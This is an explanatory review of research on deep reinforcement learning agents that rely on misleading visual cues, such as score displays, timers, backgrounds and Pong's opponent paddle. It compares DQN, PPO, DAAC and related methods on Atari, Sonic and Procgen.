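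None of these papers tested what the models would have learned with the score visible, but the *Seaquest* result shows that the concern was justified. Standard DQN training doesn't hide the score, but doing so is less necessary there because the algorithm receives the true reward directly and the display can't replace it.

### DQNs that can't see the score

Zahavy and colleagues proposed training an agent without the score pixels. To isolate the effect of the score, researchers would have to compare that agent with an otherwise identical one trained with them. No published study seems to have made this comparison for a DQN, although several DQNs have learned to play without the score display.

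The first DQNs received a cropped image, and *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) describes two DQN agents for *Pac-Man* whose input showed only the playing field. Even an input of 84 by 84 pixels doesn't always include the score. The preprocessing in *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games* (2019) removed it from most games as a side effect. Anyone testing whether an agent uses the score should therefore first check that the input includes it.

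In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) trained PPO agents on images that blacked out everything except detected objects. Across six games, these agents did as well as or better than agents that saw the full frame. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, they scored 5,880 when the objects kept their original appearance, compared with 3,174 for the full frame. This masking would remove the score display unless the detector treated it as an object, but it would also remove the maze, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the display.

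The most relevant experiment on DQNs is by Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used blur maps to find parts of the screen that a strong actor-critic agent, the demonstrator, relied on but didn't need. In *Pong*, these parts included the score. They masked these parts in twelve games and trained DQNs on the masked screens. Some DQNs learned from their own play, and others learned from the play of the demonstrator, which still saw the full screen.

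Learning from the demonstrator's play causes a problem, because its actions depended on things the DQN couldn't see. A shot may have succeeded only because the demonstrator chose it at the right moment, and an ordinary DQN would overrate that shot. The researchers' Causal-DQN uses the normal training target for the action that the demonstrator took, but for every other action it uses

$$r_{\min} + \gamma \min_{s'} \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

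where $r_{\min}$ is the lowest possible reward. This target assumes that any other action would have led to the worst reward and the worst next state. The outputs are therefore cautious lower bounds on the return and not ordinary forecasts of it.

The table shows average scores after a million steps in four of the games. The ordinary DQN learned from its own play.

| Game | Hidden along with the score | Demonstrator | Ordinary DQN | Causal-DQN |
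|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pong* | The opponent's side | 20.8 | -20.8 | 21.0 |
| *Boxing* | The clock, the outer area and the right half of the ring | 89.0 | -0.6 | 71.5 |
| *Gopher* | The gopher's tunnel | 5,481 | 289 | 7,327 |
| *Chopper Command* | The radar map and remaining lives | 1,280 | 1,192 | 1,658 |

The Causal-DQN results show that a network with the standard DQN design can play these games well without seeing the score. The ordinary DQN's failure doesn't show that it needed the score, because the masks also hid important parts of the game and a million steps is very little training. Li and colleagues found that the ordinary DQN's scores usually began to rise after about three million steps. They didn't train an ordinary DQN on complete screens, which would have shown how much of the failure was due to the masks.

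Causal-DQN outscored the demonstrator in seven of the twelve games. Li and colleagues suggest that the demonstrator may have relied on misleading features, such as the score, that the masks hid from the DQN. This is possible, but the two agents also had different network designs and training methods. Restoring the score while keeping the other areas masked would show whether the display made a difference.

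## Timers, backgrounds and level length in Sonic and Procgen

A timer on the screen can be as useful a cue as a score display, because both change steadily as an agent moves through a level. Clouds and wallpaper can also serve as cues if they differ from place to place. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) uses the term observational overfitting for agents that do well in training by relying on parts of the picture that don't affect how the game works. The paper reports signs of it in *Sonic the Hedgehog*.

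In *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Raileanu and Fergus (2021) argue that predicting value encourages this kind of overfitting, because the reward still to come depends on which level the agent is in, even when the best action doesn't. They studied PPO and agents built on it, not DQNs.

### Sonic's clock and clouds

Song and colleagues trained agents on 47 levels of *Sonic* and tested them on 11 others. They rewarded the agents for horizontal progress and continued training until the reward reached 5,000. Saliency maps made with Greydanus and colleagues' blur method highlighted the timer in the top-left corner, along with clouds and textures in the background.

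The timer and the background in *Sonic* are both good indicators of progress. The background slides backwards as Sonic runs forwards. The timer can serve the same purposes as the score in *Amidar*, because both games are deterministic.

Song and colleagues also trained an agent on images showing only the scoreboard, and it still reached 5,000 in training. The scoreboard was enough to do well in training, but this doesn't show that an agent with the full picture would rely on it. A second experiment gives better evidence. Covering the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training raised the average test reward from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another. The standard deviation between training runs was 40, so the gains are probably real.

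The test rewards were also small, far below 5,000, although they aren't directly comparable with that figure because the test games started from various positions within the levels. Atrey and colleagues changed the score in *Amidar* while a trained agent was playing, but Song and colleagues didn't do the same with the clock. They also don't name the algorithm that trained the *Sonic* agents or specify whether the maps show effects on actions or on value estimates.

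### One game state, many decorations

To study the problem without *Sonic*'s complications, Song and colleagues model each screen as

$$\phi_\theta(s) = h(f(s), g_\theta(s))$$

Here $s$ is the underlying state of the game, such as the positions of the objects. $f$ turns it into features that work the same way in every level, $g_\theta$ turns it into decoration that depends on the level $\theta$, and $h$ combines the two into one picture. The rules and rewards are the same in every level, so if an agent does worse on new levels, the decoration must be the cause.

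A small example shows why training doesn't stop the network from depending on decoration. Suppose the state is a number $s$ and the correct output is also $s$. The screen shows two numbers, $s$ and $\theta s$, where $\theta$ is 1 in the training level and -1 in a new level. The network multiplies the first number by $k_1$ and the second by $k_2$, then adds the results.

| $k_1$ | $k_2$ | Output in the training level | Output in the new level |
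|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $s$ | $s$ |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | $s$ | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | $s$ | $-s$ |

All three networks are perfect in training. The two inputs are identical in the training level, so gradient descent always changes both weights by the same amount. If the weights start at zero, they stay equal, and training ends at the network in the middle row, which fails in the new level. Adding a training level with $\theta = -1$ would leave only the network in the top row as a solution. The same reasoning applies whether the output is an action or a value.

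Song and colleagues proved a more general result for a one-step control problem with linear policies. Gradient descent from random starting weights can't remove the part of the policy that depends on decoration, so a gap between training and test performance must remain. In simulations of a longer control problem, the gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of decorative inputs. Adding linear layers reduced the gap, even though a stack of linear layers can compute only what a single layer can.

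They then built images in which $f$ produced one half and $g_\theta$ produced the other. Of three convolutional designs, NatureCNN, the one from the 2015 DQN, did worst on new levels. The larger IMPALA network did better, and an enlarged version of it did best. The ranking is the same on *CoinRun*.

When the researchers showed the networks only the decorative half, the order was reversed. In one control task, NatureCNN, the standard DQN design, could memorize 30 levels but not 50, IMPALA could memorize 2 but not 5, and the enlarged IMPALA couldn't memorize even 2. But these networks weren't trained with Q-learning, and Song and colleagues leave open whether their findings about network size would hold for it.

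The problem is hard to detect from training scores alone. Song and colleagues trained 16 other networks, mostly designs from image classification, on 100 *CoinRun* levels. The networks all scored 9 or 10 in training and between 2.5 and 6.5 in testing. *CoinRun* levels also differ in layout, so decoration can't explain the whole gap between training and test scores.

### Two *Ninja* levels

In Song and colleagues' model, the decoration adds no information beyond what the useful features provide. Raileanu and Fergus describe a harder case, in which the decoration is the only thing on screen that indicates the correct value.

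In the Procgen game *Ninja*, the agent moves right past bombs and platforms and receives a reward of 10 when it reaches the goal. Raileanu and Fergus compare two levels whose opening screens are equivalent apart from their colours and patterns. Moving right is the best action in both, but a PPO agent finishes the level with a black background in 24 steps and the one with a blue background in 50. The goal isn't visible at the start, so the layout of the first screen doesn't indicate which level is shorter.

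The value of the first screen is the reward discounted by the number of steps, $10\gamma^{24}$ or $10\gamma^{50}$. The table also gives the value lost by standing still for one step and then playing as before, which is $(1-\gamma)$ times the first screen's value.

| | Black level | Blue level | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value, $\gamma$ = 0.99 | 7.86 | 6.05 | 1.81 |
| Cost of a wasted step, $\gamma$ = 0.99 | 0.079 | 0.061 | 0.018 |
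| Value, $\gamma$ = 0.999 | 9.76 | 9.51 | 0.25 |
| Cost of a wasted step, $\gamma$ = 0.999 | 0.0098 | 0.0095 | 0.0003 |

A critic that can't tell the levels apart does best by predicting the average, which is 6.95 when $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the levels are equally common. It is then wrong by 0.90 on both levels. It can remove this error by learning that black backgrounds go with higher values. The background doesn't affect a level's length, so this association won't help the critic in new levels.

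Raileanu and Fergus used a discount factor of 0.999, at which the two values differ by only 0.25. The agent's failures probably matter more. Their PPO agent averaged 7.3 points on its training levels, so it reached the goal in about 73 percent of games. If it finishes a short level only half the time, the first screen has a value of about 4.9 instead of 9.8. A critic can therefore improve its predictions more by recognizing the levels where the agent tends to fail than by recognizing the long ones, but both require it to identify the level.

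The PPO agent predicted a higher value for the first screen of the black level, while its estimated advantage for doing nothing was about the same in both levels. The predicted value rose almost in a straight line over the course of a *Ninja* level, as the true value does, for an agent trained on 200 levels but not for one trained on 10,000. In *Climber*, *Jumper* and *Ninja*, predictions for the opening screens of different levels became more alike as the number of training levels increased.

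These results are good evidence that the agents trained on 200 levels had memorized something about each level. That could have been wall colours or the positions of objects, which also differ between levels, rather than the background. Other cues can indicate that the goal is near. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that a *CoinRun* critic gave the end of a level a high value whether or not the coin was there, as a later section discusses.

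Raileanu and Fergus tested the effect of backgrounds directly by giving each of 1,000 screens from training levels ten new backgrounds. The value estimates of PPO agents changed more than the advantage estimates of DAAC, an agent described below that predicts advantages instead. This comparison is partly unfair, because advantages are much smaller numbers. The PPO agents' activations also changed more than DAAC's, but their action probabilities didn't clearly change more. Raileanu and Fergus call the result for action probabilities inconclusive, because several Procgen actions have the same effect, so an agent can switch between them harmlessly. The backgrounds affected what the PPO agents predicted, but the test doesn't show that they affected how well the agents played.

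### Value loss and the number of training levels

If a shared network predicts value by memorizing levels, agents with more accurate predictions might play worse on new levels. Raileanu and Fergus trained PPO agents on 200, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 levels of each Procgen game. In most games, agents trained on more levels had higher test scores but predicted value less accurately, as measured by value loss. In a single game without separate test levels, agents with a lower value loss usually play better.

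The correlation doesn't show that accurate predictions cause poor generalization. Adding training levels makes each one harder to memorize, which raises the loss, and gives the agent more varied experience, which improves play on new levels. Both would happen even if the critic had no influence on the actor. Testing the causal claim requires holding the number of levels fixed and changing how the critic affects the actor.

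### Separating the two networks

Raileanu and Fergus did this with decoupled advantage actor-critic (DAAC), which uses one network only to predict value and another to choose actions. The second network also learns to predict the advantage of each action, which gives it a richer training signal than the policy objective alone. The table compares DAAC with PPO after training on 200 levels.

| Game | PPO, training levels | PPO, new levels | DAAC, training levels | DAAC, new levels |
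|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BigFish* | 9.2 | 3.7 | 20.1 | 17.8 |
| *Ninja* | 7.3 | 5.9 | 8.8 | 6.8 |
| *Maze* | 9.1 | 5.5 | 6.6 | 5.5 |
| All 16 games, PPO = 100 | 100 | 100 | 131 | 162 |

Across the benchmark, DAAC improved more on new levels than on training levels, as the argument predicts. The results for individual games fit the argument less well. In *Maze*, the gap between training and new levels shrank only because DAAC did worse in training. In *Ninja*, the game used to motivate the argument, both scores rose but the gap grew from 1.4 to 2.0 points. PLR, a method that keeps a shared network but chooses which levels to train on, scored 7.2 on new *Ninja* levels, slightly more than DAAC.

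Two variants of DAAC help explain its overall gain. One kept the separate value network but trained the acting network to predict value instead of advantage. The other used a single network to predict both value and advantage. Both did worse than DAAC in most games, which suggests that value prediction itself harms the layers that choose actions. Adding a loss that discouraged the acting network from encoding how far through the level a screen occurs raised the average normalized test score only slightly, from 162.3 to 163.7.

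Researchers disagree about whether separating the policy and value networks is enough without the advantage prediction. Raileanu and Fergus cite earlier work in which splitting PPO into two networks made training far worse. Garcin and colleagues found that the split improved scores on both training and new levels, and that the split agent beat a shared network with four times as many parameters.

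Garcin and colleagues also derived an upper limit on how much an agent's return can fall, on average, between training levels and new ones:

$$\text{gap} \le \sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{|L|}\, I(Z_A;L)}$$

Here $|L|$ is the number of training levels, and every value lies between $-D/2$ and $D/2$. $I(Z_A;L)$ is the information that the actor's activations contain about which level the agent is in. If there are 200 levels and values can reach 10, then $D$ is 20. If the activations fully identify the level, the information is $\ln 200$, or 5.3, and the actor's return could fall by up to 4.6. If the information is 0.5, the limit drops to 1.4. The critic's activations don't appear in the formula, so a separate critic can memorize levels without raising the limit.

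However, value information can sometimes help an actor. PPG, an algorithm that periodically trains the actor's layers to predict value, also did well on Procgen. Garcin and colleagues found that this training helped only when each update used large, varied batches of experience, which presumably favour features that predict value across many levels.

### Telling only the critic which level it is

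If memorizing levels harms only the actor, giving the critic the level's number should be safe. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026) did this with PPO agents in *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* and found that it helped.

In the *Ninja* example, suppose a critic predicts a return of 6.95 for both opening screens. When the agent plays the blue level perfectly, its return is 6.05, which is 0.90 less than predicted, so PPO makes those actions less likely. A clumsy run in the black level earns 7.2, which is 0.25 more than predicted, so PPO makes its actions more likely. These errors cancel out on average, but an agent learns from a limited number of games, and each update affects which actions it tries next.

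Liu and colleagues tested the mechanism in *CartPole*, where an agent balances a pole on a cart, by training agents on two versions with different gravity. An ordinary critic's estimate for the starting position settled between the two correct values. A critic with a separate output for each version learned to distinguish them and led to higher returns. When both versions had the same gravity, the extra output made no consistent difference.

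On Procgen, the actor never received the level number. A critic that used the level number to adjust its hidden features raised the average normalized return on new levels by 21.2 percent, and one with a separate output for each level raised it by 40.8 percent. Better value predictions can therefore accompany better generalization if the actor doesn't receive the level information. These percentages aren't comparable with DAAC's, because Liu and colleagues' baseline agents scored much lower. On new *Ninja* levels, for example, their baseline averaged 3.4 points, compared with 5.9 for Raileanu and Fergus's PPO agent.

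In *BipedalWalker*, where a two-legged robot crosses varied terrain, Liu and colleagues also gave the terrain's number to the actor. Returns collapsed on both training and new terrains. Memorization alone should lower returns mainly on new terrains, so the extra input must also have interfered with learning.

### Value and policy maps at higher resolution

Saliency maps are another way to compare what the two outputs depend on. In *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026) computed gradient maps for PPO agents playing *StarPilot*, a Procgen game in which a spaceship dodges and shoots small, fast objects. They rendered the same scenes at resolutions from 48 by 48 to 112 by 112 pixels and counted a pixel as salient if its gradient was above a tenth of a near-maximum value.

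The saliency maps for the value estimate covered much of the scene at every resolution. With Impoola, which averages each feature over the whole image before the final layers, the salient share of the screen in the policy maps fell from about 28 percent at 64 by 64 pixels to 18 percent at 112 by 112. The remaining salient areas were mostly the agent's ship, nearby enemies and projectiles. With the standard IMPALA network, the policy maps stayed diffuse on new levels.

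Impoola also played better. With the widest networks, its average score on new levels across all 16 games reached 0.674 out of a possible 1 at the highest resolution. IMPALA's best was 0.527, at a resolution of 80 by 80.

Trumpp and colleagues expected broad value maps because the value of a state depends on the whole scene. A critic that used the background to recognize the level would also produce a broad map, and gradients don't show which explanation is correct. The maps are consistent with Raileanu and Fergus's argument, but they come from one game, and Trumpp and colleagues didn't alter the background to see whether the value estimate changed.

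### What follows for a deep Q-network

A DQN has no separate actor, so it can't confine level information to the part that predicts value. Its Q-values must differ between the black and blue *Ninja* levels to be correct. Raileanu and Fergus note that Q-learning doesn't pose the same challenges as their own setting, since it doesn't learn a policy directly. But a DQN still ranks actions using hidden layers trained to predict value.

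That influence could be strong in *Ninja*. Suppose that both levels are equally common in a DQN's replay memory, as are moving right and standing still. With $\gamma$ at 0.999, a network that can tell the actions apart but not the levels is wrong by about 0.125, for a squared error of 0.016. A network that can tell the levels apart but not the actions is wrong by about 0.005, for a squared error of 0.00002. Learning which level it is in therefore reduces the network's loss over 600 times as much as learning that moving right is better. Fatal mistakes affect the loss much more, since walking into a bomb would lower the correct Q-value from nearly 10 to 0.

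If a new level has a black background, the DQN may overestimate every Q-value by about the same amount and still move right. But the greedy action stays the same only if the errors for different actions are within about 0.01 of each other. If the error were 0.25 for moving right and 5 percent larger for standing still, the DQN would stand still instead.

Liu and colleagues tested only PPO, but a dueling network could in principle receive the level number in its value stream alone. The advantage stream would choose actions, so the agent could play new levels without the number. But the two streams share convolutional layers, and value prediction would still influence those.

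*Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) provides the closest evidence about learning. It compares PPO and DAAC on Procgen using update dimension, a measure that is high when learning about one screen has little effect on the network's output for others. DAAC's critic had a markedly higher update dimension than the other networks in every game, at least early in training. It was also the only network trained purely on temporal-difference errors, the kind that a DQN minimizes. A DQN may therefore also tend to learn about each screen separately, which would make memorizing levels easier.

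In the original Procgen experiments, PPO performed more consistently across the benchmark than Rainbow, a value-based agent, although Rainbow did better in several games. EDE, a 2023 agent that explores with an ensemble of Q-value distributions, was the first value-based agent to match the best methods of its time on Procgen. These scores show that Q-learning can generalize to new levels, but not whether the Q-values depend on backgrounds. Repeating Raileanu and Fergus's background swap on such an agent and recording how often the greedy action changes would test this.

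### Training Q-functions to ignore backgrounds

Researchers have trained Q-functions to ignore backgrounds, mostly in SAC (soft actor-critic). SAC has a separate actor, but its critic estimates Q-values and learns from a replay memory, so it resembles a DQN more than PPO's critic does. Many methods alter the training images. DrQ shifts each image slightly and averages the Q-values and training targets over several copies. SVEA alters only the image whose Q-value the network is learning and computes the target from an unaltered one, so the network learns to estimate the same Q-value despite the change.

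Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues, in *Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning*, use saliency maps for the same purpose. Their method, SGQN, keeps only the most salient pixels of each image and adds a penalty if this changes the Q-value:

$$L_C = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(Q(s,a) - Q(s \odot M, a)\right)^2\right]$$

Here $M$ is 1 for the most salient pixels and 0 elsewhere. The network must also predict $M$ from the image blended with a random photograph, which encourages it to find the same important pixels despite the clutter.

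Bertoin and colleagues trained agents on five simulated control tasks with a fixed background, then replaced the background with videos. In a harder test, the videos also replaced the ground and shadows. The table gives the average return, out of a maximum of 1,000.

| Method | New background | New background, ground and shadows |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 286 | 125 |
| DrQ | 622 | 129 |
| SVEA | 836 | 468 |
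| SGQN | 906 | 748 |

On the harder test, either part of SGQN alone reached a return of only about 370, so the two parts work much better together. SGQN's return was 938 in the original setting, and it lost little of that when only the background changed.

These tests don't cover a cue like Sonic's clock, because the background stayed the same throughout training and so gave no information about future reward. SGQN also depends on the early saliency maps being reasonably good. If a Q-function relied on a clock, the clock would be among the salient pixels, $M$ would keep it, and the penalty would not discourage its use. Training the network to predict $M$ would even encourage it to keep locating the clock.

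Bertoin and colleagues leave a DQN version of SGQN to future work. Song and colleagues covered the *Sonic* scoreboard with a black rectangle. This method would work with any algorithm, but a researcher has to know which part of the screen to cover.

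## The opponent's paddle in Pong and simplified Atari games

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) reports a misleading cue in *Pong* that nobody had suspected, although DQNs had been playing the game for about a decade. Agents that seemed to follow the ball also followed the opponent's paddle, and they played no better than chance when the opponent was invisible.

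A later study changed 17 Atari games, mostly to make them easier, and most agents' scores fell sharply. This is good evidence that the agents had learned narrow skills, but weaker evidence that they relied on a proxy, because a network can also fail when a screen is merely unfamiliar.

### A second way to find the ball

In *Pong*, the agent controls the right-hand paddle and the computer controls the left. A player scores when the other misses the ball, and the first to 21 wins, so the agent's final score lies between -21 and 21. The computer moves its paddle down when the ball is below it and up when the ball is above it, so the paddle's height closely follows the ball's, with a small delay.

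Delfosse and colleagues measured how closely the opponent's paddle follows the ball by letting an agent play at random for 100,000 frames and recording both heights every ten frames. The correlation was 0.996. If the heights are spread evenly over the 156 pixels that a paddle can cover, an estimate of the ball's height from the opponent's paddle is typically off by about 4 pixels. The agent's own paddle is 16 pixels tall, so this is usually accurate enough to hit the ball. The opponent's paddle may even be a more reliable cue than the ball itself, since the ball flickers on screen.

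Training on ordinary play does little to make an agent rely on the ball rather than the opponent's paddle. Suppose an agent aims the centre of its paddle at a weighted average of the ball's height and the opponent's height. The ball will arrive at height 60, and the agent's paddle extends 8 pixels to either side of its centre. The table shows where the agent aims if the opponent is also at 60, as it normally would be, and if the opponent has stopped at 120.

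| Weight on the opponent | Aim, opponent at 60 | Aim, opponent at 120 | Result with opponent at 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 | Hit |
| 0.1 | 60 | 66 | Hit |
| 0.2 | 60 | 72 | Miss |
| 1 | 60 | 120 | Miss |

All four agents play equally well in the ordinary game. When the opponent stops, an agent that relies on the ball for 80 percent of its aim is as sure to miss as one that ignores the ball. A large drop in score can therefore show that an agent depends on the opponent's paddle, but not how strongly.

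The agent scores in *Pong* when the opponent fails to reach the ball, so an accurate forecast of return should take the position of the opponent's paddle into account. The paddle is a proxy only when the network uses it to locate the ball.

### Reading an agent's rules

Delfosse and colleagues found the cue with a SCoBot (successive concept bottleneck agent), which receives a list of objects and their properties instead of pixels. Fixed functions compute relations between the objects, such as the vertical distance between two of them. A small network, trained with PPO, uses these numbers to choose an action. The researchers then convert the network into a decision tree, so people can follow the comparisons that lead to the chosen action for any screen.

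In one *Pong* example, the tree compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. To check whether this mattered, the researchers made the opponent invisible while it went on playing. The tree agents fell to the level of random play. PPO agents that had learned from pixels with the standard DQN network design also fell to that level, after averaging 16.4 points in the ordinary game. Delfosse and colleagues write that DQNs suffered similar drops, but don't give their scores. They describe one DQN that beat the visible opponent easily but couldn't return the ball when the opponent was hidden.

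Saliency maps had not revealed the problem. For both PPO and DQN agents, they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would hope for a good player. The maps correctly included the opponent's paddle, but a viewer would naturally assume that the agent used its position to hit the ball past it.

The researchers then removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained new tree agents. These averaged 17.5 points, compared with 17.2 for the agents that could see the opponent, and they also played well when it was hidden. An agent can win without seeing the opponent by hitting the ball with the edge of its paddle, which sends the ball off at a steep angle and makes it hard for the opponent to reach. Another remedy was to keep the opponent visible but add a reward for keeping the agent's paddle level with the ball. Agents trained this way didn't rely on the opponent.

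The decision tree is direct evidence only about its own agent. Nobody can read a convolutional network's rules in the same way, so the evidence against the PPO agents and DQNs that learned from pixels is the drop in their scores.

### Changing games through the console's memory

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, applied the same kind of test to many more games. They built HackAtari, a collection of more than 224 variations on 33 Atari games. The games' source code isn't public, so HackAtari changes the console's working memory while a game runs.

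In *Pong*, HackAtari reads the byte that stores the ball's horizontal speed to tell which way the ball is moving. While the ball is heading for the agent, HackAtari overwrites the opponent's vertical position with its previous value, so the opponent stands still until the agent has hit the ball. Other edits stop the cars in *Freeway*, remove the enemies from *Seaquest*, or recolour the player in *Boxing*.

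Farebrother, Machado and Bowling had already tested DQNs on altered Atari games in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN* (2018), using other modes of the games the networks had trained on. Blüml and colleagues cite that work as showing that DQNs can't transfer to more complicated versions of a game without further training. But they point out that a lower score on a harder game doesn't show that an agent had learned the original game for the wrong reasons. They therefore looked for simplifications, which they define as changes after which people play at least as well as before.

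They tested several kinds of agent, all trained only on the original games:

- **Value-based agents:** DQN and three descendants. C51 predicts a distribution of returns, M-DQN adds a term to the reward that makes training more stable, and i-DQN learns a sequence of Q-functions, each of which provides the training target for the next. (This i-DQN has nothing to do with the interpretable DQN of the same name described earlier.)
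- **Actor-critic agents:** PPO and IMPALA, both learning from pixels.
- **Object-based agents:** SCoBots and several PPO agents that received object lists or images with the background removed.

The pixel-based agents trained for 200 million frames, and each then played 30 games of every version. At each step, the console had a 25 percent chance of repeating the agent's previous action, a common way to add randomness to Atari games. The paper mentions 30 variations of the 17 games in its text but lists 32 in its appendix. The DQN scored lower on 27 of those 32 than on the original games.

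### How people did on the same games

To check that the changes really were simplifications, Blüml and colleagues recruited people online to play 15 of the games, with one variation of each. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played the variation for 15. They paid a bonus for high scores. They give the number of participants as both 128 and 134. The correct figure is probably 128, the only one the paper explains. According to the appendix, 160 people took part, and the researchers excluded those who had technical trouble, stopped playing or didn't finish.

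The table compares the average scores of two agents and the participants in six of the games.

| Game and change | DQN, before | DQN, after | IMPALA, before | IMPALA, after | People, before | People, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pong*, opponent stands still | 19 | -15 | 9 | 6 | -15.2 | -12.2 |
| *Freeway*, cars stopped | 27 | 0 | 33 | 35 | 17.7 | 35.8 |
| *Boxing*, player coloured red | 92 | -2 | 94 | -3 | -2.8 | -0.9 |
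| *Kangaroo*, monkeys and coconuts removed | 9,669 | 19 | 6,244 | 0 | 460 | 2,431 |
| *Seaquest*, enemies removed | 5,916 | 268 | 951 | 0 | 2,626 | 12,192 |
| *Ms. Pac-Man*, different maze | 4,232 | 602 | 3,652 | 631 | 997 | 674 |

People's average scores rose in 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in *Bank Heist* and more clearly in *Ms. Pac-Man*. In seven of the 13 games, including *Pong*, the confidence intervals for the two versions overlap, so those increases are less certain. They could still be real, because each person played both versions. The evidence for improvement is strongest in *Asterix*, *Bowling*, *Freeway*, *Kangaroo*, *River Raid* and *Seaquest*.

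Blüml and colleagues measured each agent's performance by how far its score exceeded that of random play. IMPALA lost more than half of its performance in 10 of the 15 games, and the researchers report that the other deep agents lost even more. The DQN lost more than half in 14. In *Bowling*, both agents knocked down more pins after the change, but their measured performance fell because the score of random play rose by more.

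The percentages also don't show how weak the human players were. In ordinary *Pong*, they lost by 15 points on average, only about 5 points better than random play, so their scores had little room to fall. After the change, they lost by 12 points and the DQN by 15. The DQN and the participants also ended up with similar scores in *Boxing* and *Ms. Pac-Man*. In all three games, people differed from the DQN in starting with much lower scores. But in *Freeway*, *Kangaroo* and *Seaquest*, people far outscored the DQN on the changed version.

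### Stopped cars and new colours

*Freeway* is the most striking failure because the player has so little to do, only moving a chicken up and down to cross a ten-lane road. With the cars stopped, people made almost 36 crossings, so holding the joystick up was probably enough, but the DQN made none. At some point on the way, its Q-value for staying put or going back must have been higher than for going forward.

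The stationary cars alone don't explain why the agents failed. When all the cars stopped at the edge of the screen, C51, PPO and M-DQN made between 34 and 40 crossings, more than in the ordinary game. In the version that people played, where some cars stood elsewhere, the same three agents made fewer than 8. The DQN did badly in both versions, with 6 crossings in the first and none in the second.

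Changing colours had equally uneven effects. In *Breakout*, the DQN's score fell from 123 to 4 when the paddle and ball turned red, but rose to 144 when all the bricks turned red. In earlier experiments on DQNs, new brick colours could be very harmful at some stages of training. The networks receive greyscale images, so a new colour changes only the brightness of what they receive, and some colours change it more than others.

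Even a small shift in position can lower a DQN's score. In *Space Invaders*, HackAtari moved the player's protective shields one pixel to the right, a change people often don't notice. The DQN's score fell from 4,173 to 1,314, and a three-pixel shift lowered it to 475. But some simplifications helped. When the flying enemies in *StarGunner* stopped moving, the DQN scored 235,031 points, four times as many as before.

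IMPALA was the most robust of the pixel-based agents and lost only 3 points in *Pong*, so not every agent that learns from pixels depends heavily on the opponent's movement. Blüml and colleagues suggest that the way IMPALA collects and corrects its data may explain this, but they didn't test it. Its larger network could also be a reason. The main text contrasts that network with the other agents' standard design, but the appendix describes the PPO agents as having an IMPALA-style network too. The comparison therefore can't separate the effects of the network and the algorithm.

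### Hiding everything except the objects

If agents pick up misleading cues from the picture, one remedy is to show them less of it. Blüml and colleagues tried this shortly before the HackAtari study, with PPO agents whose images contained only the detected objects. The table shows how these agents did in *Pong* when the opponent stood still.

| What the PPO agent received | Ordinary *Pong* | Opponent stands still |
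|---|---|---|
| Full frame | 21 | -4.4 |
| Objects in their original appearance | 21 | 20 |
| A white box for each object | 21 | 11.3 |
| A list of object properties | 21 | -21 |

Masking greatly reduced the problem, even though the masked images still showed the opponent's paddle. The agent that received a list of objects did worst, so dividing a screen into objects doesn't by itself prevent an agent from using the wrong one.

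The researchers' explanation is that networks rely on whichever useful feature is easiest to extract. In a list, the opponent's height is as easy to use as the ball's. In an image, convolutional layers combine nearby areas first, and the ball is close to the agent's paddle when the agent has to hit it. This may explain why masked images worked better than lists, but not why they worked better than full frames, since the agents given full frames also had convolutional layers. *Pong* has almost no background to remove, so perhaps the ball was easier to detect in the masked images.

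The results also varied a good deal between games and training runs. For the agents that saw white boxes, the confidence interval ran from -2 to 20. In the HackAtari study, the scores of agents that saw the objects in their original appearance fell from 18 to 12. This drop was larger than the one in the table but far smaller than the drop for agents that saw full frames.

In other games, masking protected the agents against new colours but not against new behaviour. When the *Boxing* players changed colour, the score of the agent that saw full frames fell from 96 to -2, while the score of the agent that saw white boxes fell only from 99 to 96. When the cars in *Freeway* were stopped, none of the agents averaged more than 8 crossings.

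Masking can create a new weakness. In *River Raid*, the player flies a jet along a river and has to avoid the banks, which the masks remove. Masked agents still learned to play the ordinary game, presumably by memorizing the river's course. When the researchers made the river straight, the score of the masked agent that saw objects in their original appearance fell from 7,939 points to 2,904, while that of a DQN that saw full frames rose from 8,987 to 13,066.

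### Does a lower score reveal a shortcut?

Blüml and colleagues conclude from the HackAtari results that deep agents consistently rely on shortcuts and choose the right actions for the wrong reasons. But an agent may do badly on a changed game even if it didn't rely on any shortcut in the original.

A network that recognizes the ball in *Breakout* by its brightness may fail to detect it once it is red. Such a network was tracking the right object, but its detector worked for only one shade of grey. Shifting the shields in *Space Invaders* likewise didn't break any misleading connection between a cue and reward, because the shields protect the player as well as before. The DQN's lower score shows that its play was tuned to precise positions.

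In other games, the change removed the rewards that the agent had learned to collect. In *Kangaroo*, a mother kangaroo climbs to the top floor to rescue her joey, but an agent can earn more points by staying at the bottom and punching monkeys. An agent that learned to do this loses its source of points when the monkeys are removed. Removing the enemies from *Seaquest* likewise leaves only the divers as a source of points, and the *Seaquest* agent described earlier never collected enough divers to earn points for them. These agents had correctly learned where the points were in training but had not learned a second way to score. This failure is different from mistaking a cue for the thing it accompanies.

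Blüml and colleagues answer the objection that agents merely adapt badly by pointing out that their changes make the games easier for people. Where people's scores clearly rose, the changed game can't be harder for everyone. But this doesn't show that the changed screens were equally familiar to people and networks. People have seen red objects and stationary cars before and can recognize them in a new game. A DQN's filters were learned only from its training screens, so its response to a new screen depends on how those filters happen to generalize.

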